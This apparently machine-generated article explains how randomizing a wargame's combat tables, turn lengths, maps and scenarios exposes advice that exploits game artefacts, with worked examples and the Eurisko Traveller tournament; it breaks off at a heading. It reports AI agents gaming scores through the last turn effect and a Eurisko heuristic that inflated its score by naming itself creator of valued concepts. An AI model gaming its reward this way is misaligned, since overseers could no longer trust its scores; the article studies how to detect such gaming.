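# Randomizing the rules, abstractions and scenarios of wargames to prevent overfitting

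## How a wargame scores strategic advice, and what it means to overfit one

A wargame is a simulation of conflict in which the players' decisions change the course of events. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, test plans and compare equipment before buying it, and businesses and emergency services also run them. The modern form began in Prussia, where in 1824 Lieutenant von Reisswitz showed the chief of the general staff a game of troop manoeuvres on a map, which built on his father's work. Other armies soon copied it. Many later wargames run on computers, and many end in a numerical score.

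When a wargame produces a score, people are tempted to use the game to test strategic advice. A staff officer, a planning program or a language model proposes a plan, somebody plays it out, and a good result counts in its favour. Here, the adviser is whoever or whatever proposes the plan, and an exercise run is one complete play of the game, from opening situation to final score.

An adviser can score well on this test by understanding the game rather than war. Wargames have combat tables with sharp thresholds, maps made of hexagons, and final turns after which nothing has consequences, and a plan that relies on any of these may fail in a real war. One countermeasure is to change the rules, simplifications and scenario from run to run, so that a trick fitted to one version of the game stops working in the next.

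### The parts of a wargame

NATO's wargaming handbook defines a wargame by players who make decisions, friction that the game's mechanics introduce, and feedback. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) gives a longer list that includes aims, a scenario, a simulation, data and a procedure for settling results. A simple board game has most of these elements. It has two sides, conventionally Blue for friendly forces and Red for the enemy. The map is a grid of hexagons, and each unit is a counter with a combat strength and a movement allowance. Play is divided into turns, and the time each turn represents can vary. In *Rules for Wargames*, the rules of a configurable simulator, the user can set it in hours, days or months.

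That stretch of simulated time is the time step, and it limits how often a player can react. In Flashpoint Campaigns, a commercial game of land warfare, the player can enter orders only at a few points, and between them can only watch 15 to 30 minutes of simulated fighting, as *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports, a review by Goodman, Risi and Lucas for the British defence ministry's laboratory. Time steps and hexagons are both abstractions, simplifications that the game uses in place of the real thing.

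Wargames traditionally settle a battle with a combat results table, which turns a force ratio and a die roll into an outcome. A wargame designer works through the arithmetic in *Combat Resolution*. Twelve strength points attacking four make a ratio of 3:1, so the player rolls a die and reads the result from the 3:1 column, typically losses or a retreat. Nine points against six make 1.5:1, which most classic systems round down to 1:1. On a table with whole-number columns, an attacker facing six points therefore fights at 1:1 with anything from six to eleven points, and a twelfth point moves the battle to the 2:1 column. That step is an artefact, a feature of the game with no counterpart in a real battle. Its position depends on the publisher, since some round up at the half, which puts the step at nine points.

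Some wargames are deterministic, while others use dice to add uncertainty. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) gives the example of a naval gun that fires 100 rounds, each with a one-in-four chance of hitting. A deterministic game awards 25 hits every time, while a stochastic game lets the total vary. The Ministry of Defence wants chance in every wargame because it is always present in war. But rolling dice doesn't change the rules. The odds printed in the table stay fixed, so an adviser can learn them.

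Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules determine the outcome. In free adjudication, umpires decide by professional judgement, and in semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that an umpire may overrule. Some games leave the outcome to discussion among the players and umpires. According to Turnitsa, rigid adjudication is fast if the system works well, while free adjudication covers situations that the rules didn't foresee but takes up umpires' time and introduces their bias.

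Rigid rules treat every adviser alike, but an adviser can learn them. An umpire can throw out an absurd manoeuvre, but umpires have habits that an adviser can learn too. War Room's *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* describes how a few seminars at the US Army War College returned to something close to free adjudication in the academic year 2026, because rigid games tend to drift away from reality and focus attention on their own rules. The instructors settled large battles themselves and had a language model compare the two sides' plans and recommend outcomes. They gave the model no criteria, and it compared the plans on risk against decisiveness, on how well they combined land, sea, air and other domains, and on their use of allies. The article reports no student who wrote plans to suit those preferences, but a student who had noticed them could have done so.

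Unlike chess, which ends in a win, a loss or a draw, a wargame usually has several aims at once, such as taking a town while losing few soldiers and spending little. Designers often combine these aims into a single scale of victory points, using their judgement to weight each one. Goodman and colleagues warn that a poorly balanced scale can produce implausible play from AI systems, and can steer them towards strategies the designer already had in mind. They also describe the "last turn effect", in which players gamble everything on the final turn because the enemy can't punish them after the game ends. Human players do this too. Goodman and colleagues call it playing the game instead of the problem, and think AI agents are particularly prone to it unless somebody specifies the reward carefully.

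### Why anyone uses the score as evidence

A government that follows strategic advice in a war sees one outcome and never learns what the alternative would have brought. Some kinds of war have no outcomes to study. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that nuclear powers have never fought each other with nuclear weapons, which is why strategists took up gaming. A game at least lets them test two plans in the same situation, as many times as they have time for.

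According to the UK Ministry of Defence's wargaming handbook, no two runs of a wargame are the same, because players make different choices each time. A wargame can show that something is plausible, but not that it is probable. A single run may also teach a false lesson, so the handbook proposes playing several games, perhaps with different scenarios, starting conditions or players.

In one of its case studies, FMC Corporation, which built the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, commissioned a game at the end of the Cold War about a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The company's team could not reach a deal in the game and came to think that another partner would be better. The head of the firm refused to believe this at first, but gave way after his staff replayed the game several times with different base assumptions and got the same result. The replays gave good reason to think that the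 conclusion did not depend on a single assumption, but they could not establish whether the merger would have been a mistake.

Occasionally, real events do show whether a game was right. During the Second World War, a Royal Navy gaming unit correctly concluded that German submarines were entering convoys instead of firing from outside them. Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that the games at the US Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. These are real successes, but they come from a handbook written to revive wargaming, which was a strong reason to include them, and nobody has a comparable list of plans that did well in games and badly afterwards.

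Panda and Reddie raise a more basic objection. They consider it a category error to treat a wargame as an optimization problem, a search for the best move in a defined set. They see wargames as a way to study how people judge and decide under pressure, and they argue that games language models play among themselves produce data about language models. This objection is sound against anyone who uses such games to forecast human behaviour. It has less force when a ministry wants to know whether a program's advice is any good, because the ministry then needs data about the program. But the ministry still has to explain why advice that beat a simulated enemy would work against a human one.

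### Overfitting and the two gaps

In machine learning, a program overfits when it learns its particular training examples at the expense of performing well on what it meets later. Goodman and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where a program can memorize a route through one level if the ghosts move predictably, but that route won't help on the next level. They add that overfitting to the set-up is welcome in chess or Go, since the board never changes and learning to play chess with half the pawns would be wasted effort. Wargame users, however, care about the conflict the game represents. Overfitting to a wargame means scoring well through features of the game that would not help in that conflict.

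Part of this is measurable. A variant is one version of the exercise, with its own rules, abstractions and scenario settings, and the variant distribution is the set of variants that a tester can draw, with the probability of each. Suppose the adviser works out its plan on some variants while the tester keeps others back. The variants kept back are the held-out variants. Two differences then matter:

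- held-out gap = mean score on the development variants − mean score on the held-out variants
- real-world gap = mean score on the held-out variants − value of the advice in the real conflict

The held-out gap and the real-world gap add up to the total amount by which the development score overstates the value of the advice, because the held-out mean cancels. Suppose a plan averages 80 points on the variants used to develop it and 65 on those kept back. Its held-out gap is 15. If the plan would score 40 points in the actual war, the real-world gap is another 25, but nobody can determine the 40. Even the unit is doubtful, because someone would have to decide how many victory points a lost division or a saved city is worth. The real-world gap may be negative if the game is harsher than the war.

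Randomization directly affects only the held-out gap. A trick might gain 20 points where the combat table has a certain threshold, and nothing elsewhere. If one variant in ten has that threshold, the trick adds two points to the average, and an adviser has little reason to build a plan around it. If every variant has the threshold, the trick adds 20 points to both the development mean and the held-out mean, so the held-out gap doesn't change and the entire unearned gain falls in the real-world gap. A feature present in every variant is a shared regularity. Exploits that depend on one survive any amount of redrawing, so advice can be bad even when the held-out gap is zero.

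A held-out gap can also appear because the held-out variants are harder, so the tester should draw both groups at random from the same distribution or measure how much an untuned plan loses on the held-out group. Noise is a bigger problem. If a plan wins about 60% of its runs, five runs on each group of variants give the difference between the two win rates a standard error of roughly 31 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. A thousand runs on each group reduce it to about two points. Goodman and colleagues put the usual number of runs with human players in the low single digits, compared with thousands for a computer game with AI on both sides, so the measurement is practical mainly when no people are playing.

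### When the game varies, and what the adviser knows about it

Varying the wargame during training, or while a planner is still tuning a plan, is meant to shrink the held-out gap by removing the advantage of narrow tricks. Varying it during testing measures the gap without changing the advice. A tester can do either without the other. The two are easily confused in practice, because once the adviser uses held-out results to revise its plan, those variants become development variants and the tester needs new ones.

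It also matters whether the adviser learns the rules of the drawn variant before choosing (disclosed variation) or not (hidden variation). In the rounding example, suppose six points are defending and the attacker wants the 2:1 column. An adviser who knows that the table rounds down sends twelve points, and one who knows that it rounds up sends nine. Both are adapting to the rules, but both are also exploiting the table. An adviser who does not know the rule has to choose a force that does tolerably either way, perhaps twelve points, even though three of them might have been useful elsewhere. Hidden variation is therefore the harder test of whether a plan depends on a detail of the rules, although an adviser who knows the variant distribution can still calculate the best bet against it. Disclosed variation mostly tests whether the adviser can reason from rules it has not seen before. A real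 commander usually has a good map but no table of odds, which suggests disclosing the terrain and hiding the combat results.

Much of the experimental work on these questions comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action according to its policy, the learned rule that maps observations to actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. An episode is one complete run from start to finish. The agent learns in training environments, and researchers then measure it in test environments. In a wargame, the agent is the adviser, an episode is an exercise run, each environment is a variant, and the rewards add up to the score.

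The work that Goodman and colleagues reviewed in 2020 includes variation both in training and at test time. When OpenAI trained a program for the team game Dota 2, it had to randomize the choice of heroes and the items they bought before robust strategies emerged. Two programming competitions, one on a simplified real-time strategy game and one on a collection of small arcade-style games, tested entries on maps that included some the programmers had never seen. The winners relied mostly on planning and search, with little direct reinforcement learning. Such programs try out moves in a working copy of the rules before acting, so a new map hurts their performance much less than it hurts that of a program that has memorized good responses to the old maps. Goodman and colleagues also noted that some papers used games with many scenarios but trained and tested on just one, so their scores don't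 measure the held-out gap.

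## One small battle with its combat table, turn length, map and scenario changed

In an invented battle, Red holds a town with 4 strength points, and Blue has to decide how many of its own to send. Points sent to the town cannot be used elsewhere. Blue then rolls one die. The attack succeeds on five of the six faces at a force ratio of 3:1 or better, and on three at any lower ratio. The battle is small enough to calculate by hand what happens when a tester changes the combat table, turn length, map or scenario.

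### Moving the threshold in the combat table

With eleven points, Blue attacks at 2.75:1 and wins half the time. With twelve, it attacks at exactly 3:1 and wins five times in six. The twelfth point adds 1/3 to the chance of success, while the eleventh and thirteenth add nothing, so an adviser who knew this table but nothing about war would recommend twelve.

Hobby players learn to count like this. The Napoleonic Wargame Club's course *Melee Calculations* teaches members to turn troop strengths into odds before they attack, for a series of computer games in which a published table decides hand-to-hand fighting. A program could learn to do the same. Goodman and colleagues suggest that AI systems for wargames could tune the settings of hand-written scripts, including the minimum odds at which a unit attacks. A system that tuned this setting on Blue's table alone would probably choose 3:1.

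Now suppose the tester draws a new threshold for each run, with every value between 2.5 and 3.5 equally likely, and doesn't tell the adviser what it is. Eleven points reach the threshold in a quarter of the draws, twelve in half, thirteen in three quarters and fourteen in all of them. Blue's chance of success therefore rises from 1/2 with ten points to 5/6 with fourteen. Each extra point adds 1/12, so the twelfth no longer matters more than the others. Whether Blue should send one more point depends on whether a 1/12 better chance of taking the town is worth more than what that point could do elsewhere, which is the kind of choice real commanders face.

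If the tester announces the threshold before Blue chooses, the adviser again sends just enough points to meet it, as it did when it knew how the table rounded. This takes between eleven and fourteen points, 12.5 on average, and always gets the 5/6 chance. An adviser that doesn't know the threshold has to send fourteen to be sure of the same chance.

Hidden variation doesn't remove every trick either. Below the threshold, this table gives Blue a 1/2 chance however few troops it sends, so a single point attacking four wins half the time. If there were twelve such towns, Blue could attack each with one point and expect to take six. This plan is absurd, but it works equally well at any threshold between 2.5 and 3.5. A published table would have separate columns for lower ratios, which would make the trick less extreme, but the odds would still be flat within each column. To remove the trick,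 the tester would have to change the shape of the table as well as the threshold.

The range of thresholds may also be in the wrong place. The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus the 752 Case Division-level Data Base* (2019) compares the army's rule of thumb, that an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, with battles fought between 1904 and 1991. Attackers won more than half the time at ratios between 1 and 1.49, and 83% of the time between 2.50 and 2.99. In the institute's *Force Ratios and CRTs*, which gives figures for Europe in 1944, 21% of the 48 attacks at ratios between 1.15 and 1.88 failed, and none of the 42 at 2.71 or above did. It contrasts these results with a 1960s combat results table from the publisher Avalon Hill, on which an attacker at 1:1 wins one time in three.

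Neither set of battles has a jump at 3:1. But commanders choose when to attack, and one who attacks at 1.5:1 probably has some other advantage, such as surprise, so the percentages overstate what a larger force achieves by itself. The institute worried that its data included probing attacks by small parts of a large force, but removing 102 doubtful cases made little difference. The figures still cast doubt on Blue's table. If the tester only redraws the threshold around 3, every variant still treats an attack at 2.4:1 as a coin toss, and an adviser can learn that mistake however many variants it plays.

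Professional designers change combat numbers too, usually to represent new equipment. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes how RAND researchers altered the rules and engagement statistics of a commercial tabletop game to add remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, and their vulnerability to jamming, to a fight between American and Russian companies. Participants played one baseline game and one with the new vehicles. The remotely operated vehicles had disadvantages that were easy to exploit, and players often used robotic vehicles as bait.

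The games were meant to bring soldiers and engineers together to work out requirements for such systems, and two were enough to start that conversation. But they are too few to show whether the exploitable weakness comes from remote control itself or from the numbers the designers chose to represent it. Replaying the fight with stronger and weaker jamming would help distinguish these explanations. If players could exploit the vehicles only at the strongest setting, the weakness would be a poor basis for advice about what to buy.

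### Changing the length of a turn

Replacing the die roll with an exchange of fire shows the effect of turn length. Blue and Red each have 100 strength points, and each side destroys enemy strength equal to 10% of its own per hour. In each turn, Blue fires first, then Red. In a single turn of five hours, Blue destroys 50 points, and the 50 that Red has left destroy 25. The battle ends at 75 to 50. In five turns of one hour, it ends at about 63 to 58. The troops and weapons are the same in both versions, but Blue's lead falls from 25 points to about 5.

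Shorter turns reduce the lead further but never remove it. Let *a* be the share of its own strength that a side destroys in one turn, which is 0.5 for a five-hour turn and 0.1 for a one-hour turn. At the end of every turn, Blue's strength *B* and Red's strength *R* satisfy

*B*² − *R*² = *a*(100² − *BR*).

For the five-hour turn, both sides of the equation equal 3,125. Once the firing has started, *BR* is smaller than 100², so the right-hand side is positive and Blue must be ahead. After five hours, Blue leads by about 2.6 points with half-hour turns and by about half a point with six-minute turns. Randomizing the turn length therefore changes the size of the advantage from firing first, but an adviser who always recommends firing first is right in every variant.

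Simultaneous fire removes the advantage. Both sides calculate their losses from the strengths at the start of the turn, so two equal forces stay equal. The turn length still affects how many survive, because troops who die early in a turn keep firing until it ends. Each side has 50 points left after one five-hour turn and about 59 after five one-hour turns. Tossing a coin for the first shot also stops Blue from gaining on average, but whoever wins the toss still has the lead in that run, so an adviser would have good reason to spend resources on the initiative if the rules allowed it.

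Longer turns also delay a player's reactions. Suppose Red wants to withdraw as soon as it falls below 70 points. With one-hour turns, it can leave after the fourth hour with 65 points, but with one five-hour turn, it is down to 50 before it can decide to leave. A plan that depends on the enemy being unable to respond will look better with long turns, and varying the turn length is a good way to expose that dependence.

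The turn length can be hard to change in a large game with human players. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, a wargame that the US Naval War College held to support the commander of the Pacific Fleet. It had over 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. In the college's traditional games, players write orders, and adjudicators work out the results during a pause, usually overnight, before the next turn. For Global 21, the college added simulation software called Virtual Wizard, which helped determine whether each side could find and track some of the ships.

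The software needed precise courses, speeds and timings while it was running, but the players had written orders at a much higher level. The college therefore made a few players Battle Watch officers, who followed the simulated battle minute by minute and made tactical decisions within those orders. Analysts then had to separate these officers' decisions from those of the commanders. The same problem would arise in a test of strategic advice, because a good Battle Watch officer could make a bad plan succeed.

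Compton and colleagues also warn that designers may build the game around the software. If a model takes an hour to run, they may be tempted to make the turns fit that hour. The time step would then depend on the speed of a computer, which is unrelated to how quickly a fleet can react. A program that plays both sides can draw a new time step for every run, but a game with hundreds of officers and scheduled adjudicators can probably use only one or two turn lengths.

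### Turning the grid

If the map has hexagons 10 km across and Blue's reserve can move six hexagons per turn, the reserve covers 60 km by moving straight along a row, through the hexagons' sides. If it heads 30 degrees off that line, it has to zigzag. Every two moves then bring it √3 hexagon widths closer to its destination instead of two, so six moves cover about 52 km. The reserve goes about 15% farther along a row over identical ground, so an adviser can gain 8 km a turn by choosing where it starts.

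Rotating the grid by 30 degrees swaps the fast and slow directions. If the tester draws a random rotation for each run, the reserve averages about 55 km a turn in every compass direction. An adviser who has learned to attack from the east then no longer gains from it. But the players can see the hexagons, so an adviser can still find the fast directions when planning a route on the new map. The tester could prevent this by asking for orders on a map without hexagons and adding the grid afterwards.

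Smaller hexagons don't help. If they are 5 km across and the reserve can move twelve of them, it still covers 60 km in one direction and 52 km in the other. Squares are worse, because a unit can move about 41% farther in the fastest direction than in the slowest, with or without diagonal moves.

Changing the hexagon size changes the scale at which the game represents combat, and the combat table may not suit the new scale. *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat* (Davis, 1995) starts from a mathematical law for fighting at a detailed level and examines whether any such law also holds one level up, where several small fights become one large one. The answer depended on how long it takes to gather information, decide, manoeuvre and fight a breakthrough battle. Davis also found that the 3:1 rule applies at some levels of combat and fails at others. So a tester who merges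 four hexagons into one can't assume that the old table still represents the same combat correctly.

Some games replace the grid with areas of irregular shape, which removes the grain and lets the designer make areas smaller where the terrain is difficult. But the placement of the borders then affects how fast units move. A unit that moves one area per turn crosses 60 km in two turns where the areas are 30 km wide, and in three turns where they are 20 km wide. That difference belongs in the game if it represents a road or a swamp, but if the borders were drawn that way for no reason, an adviser can exploit it until the tester redraws them.

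### Changing the facts of the battle

A tester can also keep the rules and change the scenario. Suppose Red's garrison has 3, 4 or 5 points with equal probability, and Blue doesn't know which. On the original table, Blue needs 9, 12 or 15 points to reach 3:1. The ninth, twelfth and fifteenth points then each add 1/9 to its chance of success, instead of the twelfth alone adding 1/3. The effect is similar to hiding the threshold, but real commanders are often unsure how many enemies they face, so learning to handle an uncertain garrison might be useful to an adviser outside the game.

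The adviser can overfit to timing too. If Red's reinforcements always arrive at the start of turn 4, the adviser will learn to attack on turn 3. If they arrive at the start of any turn from 2 to 6 with equal probability, that attack comes too late in two cases out of five. Bad weather could halve the reserve's movement and upset a plan that depends on reaching the town in one turn, but the grid would still let the reserve move 15% farther in one direction than in another.

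Objectives should change as well. On the original table, the twelfth attacking point is worth 10 victory points if the town is worth 30, but only 2 if the town is worth 6, in which case it may do more good guarding a bridge. An adviser who has only played for a valuable town may keep sending twelve attacking points even when the town is worth less.

The last turn effect is harder to deal with. Suppose that on turn 5 a reckless attack would gain Blue 10 victory points but let Red take back 15 if there were another turn. If everybody knows the game ends on turn 5, Blue should attack. The tester could instead roll a die after turn 5 to decide whether to play another turn. If the chance of another turn is 1/2, the attack still gains 2.5 points on average, but if it is 5/6, the attack loses 2.5. In this example, the uncertain ending discourages the attack only if the chance of another turn is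 above 2/3. Crisis games with a fixed deadline have the same last turn effect.

Scenario changes can also reveal advice that works only because one side lacks something. In RAND's tabletop experiment, Red could stay in place because reconnaissance and indirect fire were relatively limited. An adviser to Red might conclude from those games that staying in place is a sound tactic. Running the game again with more artillery would test that conclusion.

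However, there are good reasons to keep a scenario fixed. Goodman and colleagues describe procurement wargames, in which a defence ministry compares a few pieces of equipment by repeating tightly controlled scenarios many times. If one tank fought in the rain and another in sunshine, the ministry would learn little about the tanks. The sensible compromise is to draw a set of scenarios and play every option in all of them. The ministry can then compare the tanks within each scenario and see whether the better one depends on the weather.

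### When a changed game stops making sense

Rules depend on each other, so changing one can make another unrealistic. When hexagons shrink from 10 km to 5 km, each covers a quarter of the ground. If the tester forgets to adjust the limit on troops per hexagon and the range of guns, four times as many troops fit into the same area, and a gun with a range of four hexagons reaches 20 km instead of 40. Advice may then do well in this variant because of the tester's oversight.

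Other faults are harder to spot. If Red has one reserve point in the original battle, and it joins the defence whenever Blue attacks with more than twelve points, Blue can do worse by sending more. With twelve points, Blue attacks at 3:1 and has an 83% chance of success. With thirteen, it faces five defenders at 2.6:1, and its chance drops to 50%. The chance doesn't recover until Blue sends fifteen. Analysts call a combat model non-monotonic when adding strength to one side makes that side's result worse.

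The following table gives Blue's chance of success, first with fixed rules and then with hidden variation. The combat threshold again varies between 2.5 and 3.5. Red's reserve joins when Blue sends more than a set number of points, which is equally likely to be 11, 12, 13 or 14.

| Blue's points | Fixed rules | Combat threshold varies | Reserve rule varies | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 50% | 58% | 50% | 58% |
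| 12 | 83% | 67% | 75% | 63% |
| 13 | 50% | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| 14 | 50% | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| 15 | 83% | 67% | 83% | 67% |

Varying the combat threshold makes the drop after twelve points smaller, and varying the reserve rule spreads it over two steps. Every extra point improves Blue's chance only when both vary, and with other numbers even varying both might not be enough.

*Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991) reports widespread reversals of this kind in a simple computer model at RAND and traces them to reinforcement decisions that depend on the state of the battle. *Reducing Non-Monotonicities In Combat Models* (Vinyard, 2001), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, sets out the rules. At each time step, every Blue soldier destroys 1/512 of a Red soldier, and every Red soldier destroys 1/2048 of a Blue one. Blue calls for 300 reinforcements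 when Red outnumbers it by four to one or when Blue falls below 80% of its initial strength, and they arrive 70 time steps later. Blue withdraws when it is outnumbered by ten to one or falls below 70% of its initial strength. Red follows similar rules with different ratios, and the model has no randomness.

When Blue starts with 900 soldiers, Red needs about 2,800 to win, and it also wins with any larger force. With 450 Blue soldiers, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red's initial force grows from 700 to 1,800. A few extra soldiers can change when one side calls for reinforcements, and therefore when they arrive. This affects the next decision, and the small initial difference can end up reversing the result. Dewar and colleagues connected this to mathematical chaos and showed that it can also happen in larger models.

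This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a game to compare plans. According to the abstract of the journal version, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), few modellers claim they can predict a battle, but many think they can use their models to find the better of two options. That comparison is reliable only if more combat power never leads to a worse outcome. An adviser that searches thousands of plans in a non-monotonic model may pick an initial force that happens to win while slightly smaller and slightly larger ones lose. The plan would really win under the model's rules, but nobody should expect it to work in a war, where a commander rarely knows either side's strength to within a few soldiers.

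Vinyard recounts a years-long dispute among analysts over whether randomization, which averages over neighbouring cases, would remedy the reversals. Louer, who had worked on a US Army campaign model in 1971, recommended varying the parameters and making the decision thresholds random. Allen, Gillogly and Dewar answered with an example in which random thresholds made the reversals worse. Cooper objected that other rules in their example had prevented the random thresholds from having any effect. He also found a simpler solution that removed the reversals without any randomness in the cases he examined, which was to have each side count its reserves before deciding to withdraw. If a bad rule causes the problem, it is better to repair the rule than to randomize it.

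Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, concluded that the placement and amount of randomness matter a great deal. Vinyard, whose thesis Lucas supervised, tested many combinations. Random casualty rates reduced his measure of non-monotonicity by four orders of magnitude on average, but some other combinations increased it by two. Rounding can also matter, because Palmore identified chaos in the computer's calculations as one cause of instability in combat simulations.

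Designers can check a variant for such faults before they use it to test advice, for example by adding troops to one side in small steps, holding everything else constant and looking for reversals. Vinyard did this for different pairs of parameters, and 78 of his 144 outcome charts contained reversals. He also kept the Red force larger but less effective than the Blue one, and warned that the model would otherwise become "a meaningless function" of its random inputs. Most of his random changes stayed within 5% of the original values.

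Such a narrow range helps keep the model coherent, but a trick may still work. If the tester moves Blue's combat threshold by only 5% either way, it stays between 2.85 and 3.15. Blue then always gets the better odds with thirteen points and never with ten or eleven. The range from 2.5 to 3.5 spreads the advantage over more point totals, but it is more likely to upset other rules. Vinyard reports that a team led by Saeger had a similar problem with a large US Army model. The team found no obvious way to know in advance which variables to change or by how much, so it recommended changing all of them and testing different amounts.

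Automatic checks can't determine whether a battle is realistic. Compton and colleagues want experts present who understand both the software and the fighting it represents, because a model can produce an answer that no experienced officer would believe. Historical data can also help check realism, but interpreting them takes considerable judgement, as the figures on force ratios show.

Some reversals may be realistic. Dewar and colleagues cautioned that chaos in a model may or may not reflect chaos on the battlefield. A real commander who sees a large attack coming may send in reserves, so the attack may do worse than a smaller one that goes unnoticed. A designer who removed every reversal could remove that possibility. But no real commander sends in the reserves at exactly thirteen points every time, and no attacker could count on it. Hiding and varying that number keeps the enemy's reaction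 in the game while making its exact timing harder to exploit.

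## The Traveller fleet tournament, whose rules were changed and which the same program won again

In July 1981, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University won a national wargame tournament with a fleet that a computer program had helped him design. The fleet exploited gaps in the rules. The organisers closed some of them, and in 1982 Lenat and the program won again with a very different fleet.

The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction series Traveller. Each player spent a trillion credits on warships, and the fleets fought in pairs over six knockout rounds. Lenat had built the program, Eurisko, to discover new concepts and rules of thumb in many fields, including mathematics and chip design. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, gives the fullest account of the two tournaments, though in it Lenat is describing his own victories.

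### How the 1981 fleet came about

The rules were more than a hundred pages long. Each ship had about 50 settings, such as the thickness of its armour and the number of each type of weapon, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Most battles needed little tactical skill, so the better design usually won. In effect, each battle was one run of an exercise that tested the fleet design, which played the role of the advice.

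Lenat described the game to Eurisko in 146 concepts, which he entered by hand, and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one huge gun. The game's designers had also arrived at about twenty large ships when they looked for the best fleet with linear programming, which assumes that costs and benefits rise in proportion. But some values in the game's tables changed in steps, and a proportional model may have missed what a player could gain from them.

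Eurisko altered the fleet, at first randomly, and simulated a battle between two versions. It compared the designs and proposed general rules to explain the result, such as preferring thicker armour. It checked these rules against its records of earlier battles. If several survived, it built fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports about 10,000 battles of two to thirty minutes each. This is compatible with the 1,300 hours of computing that Lenat reports, which would average about eight minutes per battle.

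The changes that kept winning were more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. The final fleet had 96 ships. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* (collins355), a post on a gaming forum, lists 75 of them as identical missile ships with cheap hulls made from hollowed-out asteroids. These ships were slow and heavily armoured, and made up about four fifths of the fleet's listed cost.

Most opponents brought about twenty fairly fast, lightly armoured ships with huge guns. In a typical battle, Lenat lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and his opponent lost 5. After four exchanges, Lenat had 46 ships left and his opponent had one, which Lenat destroyed in the fifth.

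Some of the fleet's tricks depended on small details of the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko therefore gave ships that needed 99 people a crew of 101, so the first such hit left 100 and had no effect on how well they fought. Because of the way the rules distributed hits, most of the ships also carried a single laser just to absorb damage.

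Another trick emerged by accident, when a tiny, agile lifeboat survived round after round of a simulated battle because none of the enemy's weapons could hit it. Lenat's fleet included a few such lifeboats, as well as ships that could destroy an enemy's lifeboats. The lifeboats decided the final, against an opponent who, like Lenat, had heavily armoured ships with few large weapons. Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave only a lifeboat in the front line, repair all his other ships behind it and start the battle again. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

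It is hard to establish how much of this was Eurisko's work. Lenat read the results after about every 12 hours of running time, removed rules of thumb he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. The program needed this supervision. In one run, according to Johnson, a rule of thumb gained a high score by finding the most valued concepts and entering its own name as their creator. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%, but also wrote that the program had come up with all the innovative designs. Outsiders could not check this for decades. The code remained unreleased until Lenat's death in 2023, according to the LessWrong website's encyclopedia entry on Eurisko, edited by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox.

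The runner-up had a similar but less extreme fleet, apparently designed without a program's help, so a person could find the main idea too. *Note to Self* (2025), a post on a wargaming blog, lists three national tournaments for the game in 1981, each with a different winner and with no play-off between the winners, so Lenat did not beat every good player in the country.

### The rule changes drafted for 1982

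Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournament play, drafted a list of changes as the first season ended. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) observed that asteroid ships and nuclear missiles had won, and that some games had run for hundreds of rounds without a result. The draft survives in an archive of Stanford computer files. The file is dated 4 February 1982 and includes comments signed BE and THS. Its name contains Lenat's initials, DBL, so he probably had a copy five months before the next tournament.

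Most of the proposals correspond to something in Lenat's fleet, although Housman was writing about the whole season and did not name Lenat.

| Exploit or problem in 1981 | Housman's proposal | What is known about 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles weighed nothing and never ran out | Ten turns of fire per turret, with extra missiles taking up space | Unknown |
| Small hits quickly disabled huge guns | Only one weapon hit in 20 damages the huge gun | Lenat reports that large weapons became much cheaper |
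| Some small ships were impossible to hit | A roll of 12 always hits a fighter | Unknown |
| Single weapons served only to absorb damage | The first hit destroys a turret battery, except on very small ships | Unknown |
| Ships could withdraw, repair and return | No repairs | Lenat confirms a ban on repairs |
| Games could go on without a result | A time limit for each turn, with a score for damage | Unknown |
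| Detachable fuel tanks helped ships meet the travel requirement | Players must provide tugs for the tanks | The tanks stayed legal, but the tug rule is unknown |

The ban on repairs countered the lifeboat trick directly, since a lifeboat could no longer give the fleet time to repair. The rule about rolling a 12 would also have helped. Two dice total 12 once in 36 throws on average, so fifty shots would have about a three in four chance of hitting a previously unhittable fighter at least once.

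Other proposals would have done less. Limiting turrets to ten turns of missiles would not have affected Lenat's typical battle, which ended after five exchanges. Housman wanted to score each side's losses as a percentage of what it had spent on its fleet, with the lower percentage winning, but this might not have changed the result either. If all the ships in a fleet cost the same and only sunk ships count, Lenat would have lost 16% to his opponent's 25% after the first exchange and 27% to 45% after the second, so he would have won even if time had run out early.

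Housman's draft does not show which rules applied at the 1982 tournament. He had tested his changes in consolation rounds, for players already out of the main competition, and planned to keep them there until somebody officially adopted them. Of the changes he proposed, Lenat's paper confirms only the ban on repairs. The lower price of large weapons may have come from elsewhere, because Housman proposed making them harder to disable, not cheaper. Players note in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* that the published game raised the maximum technology level from 12 in 1981 to 13 in 1982, and one of them adds that large guns and agility are much cheaper at the higher level. Some differences between the two winning fleets may therefore have been unrelated to closing loopholes.

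### The fleet that sank its own ships

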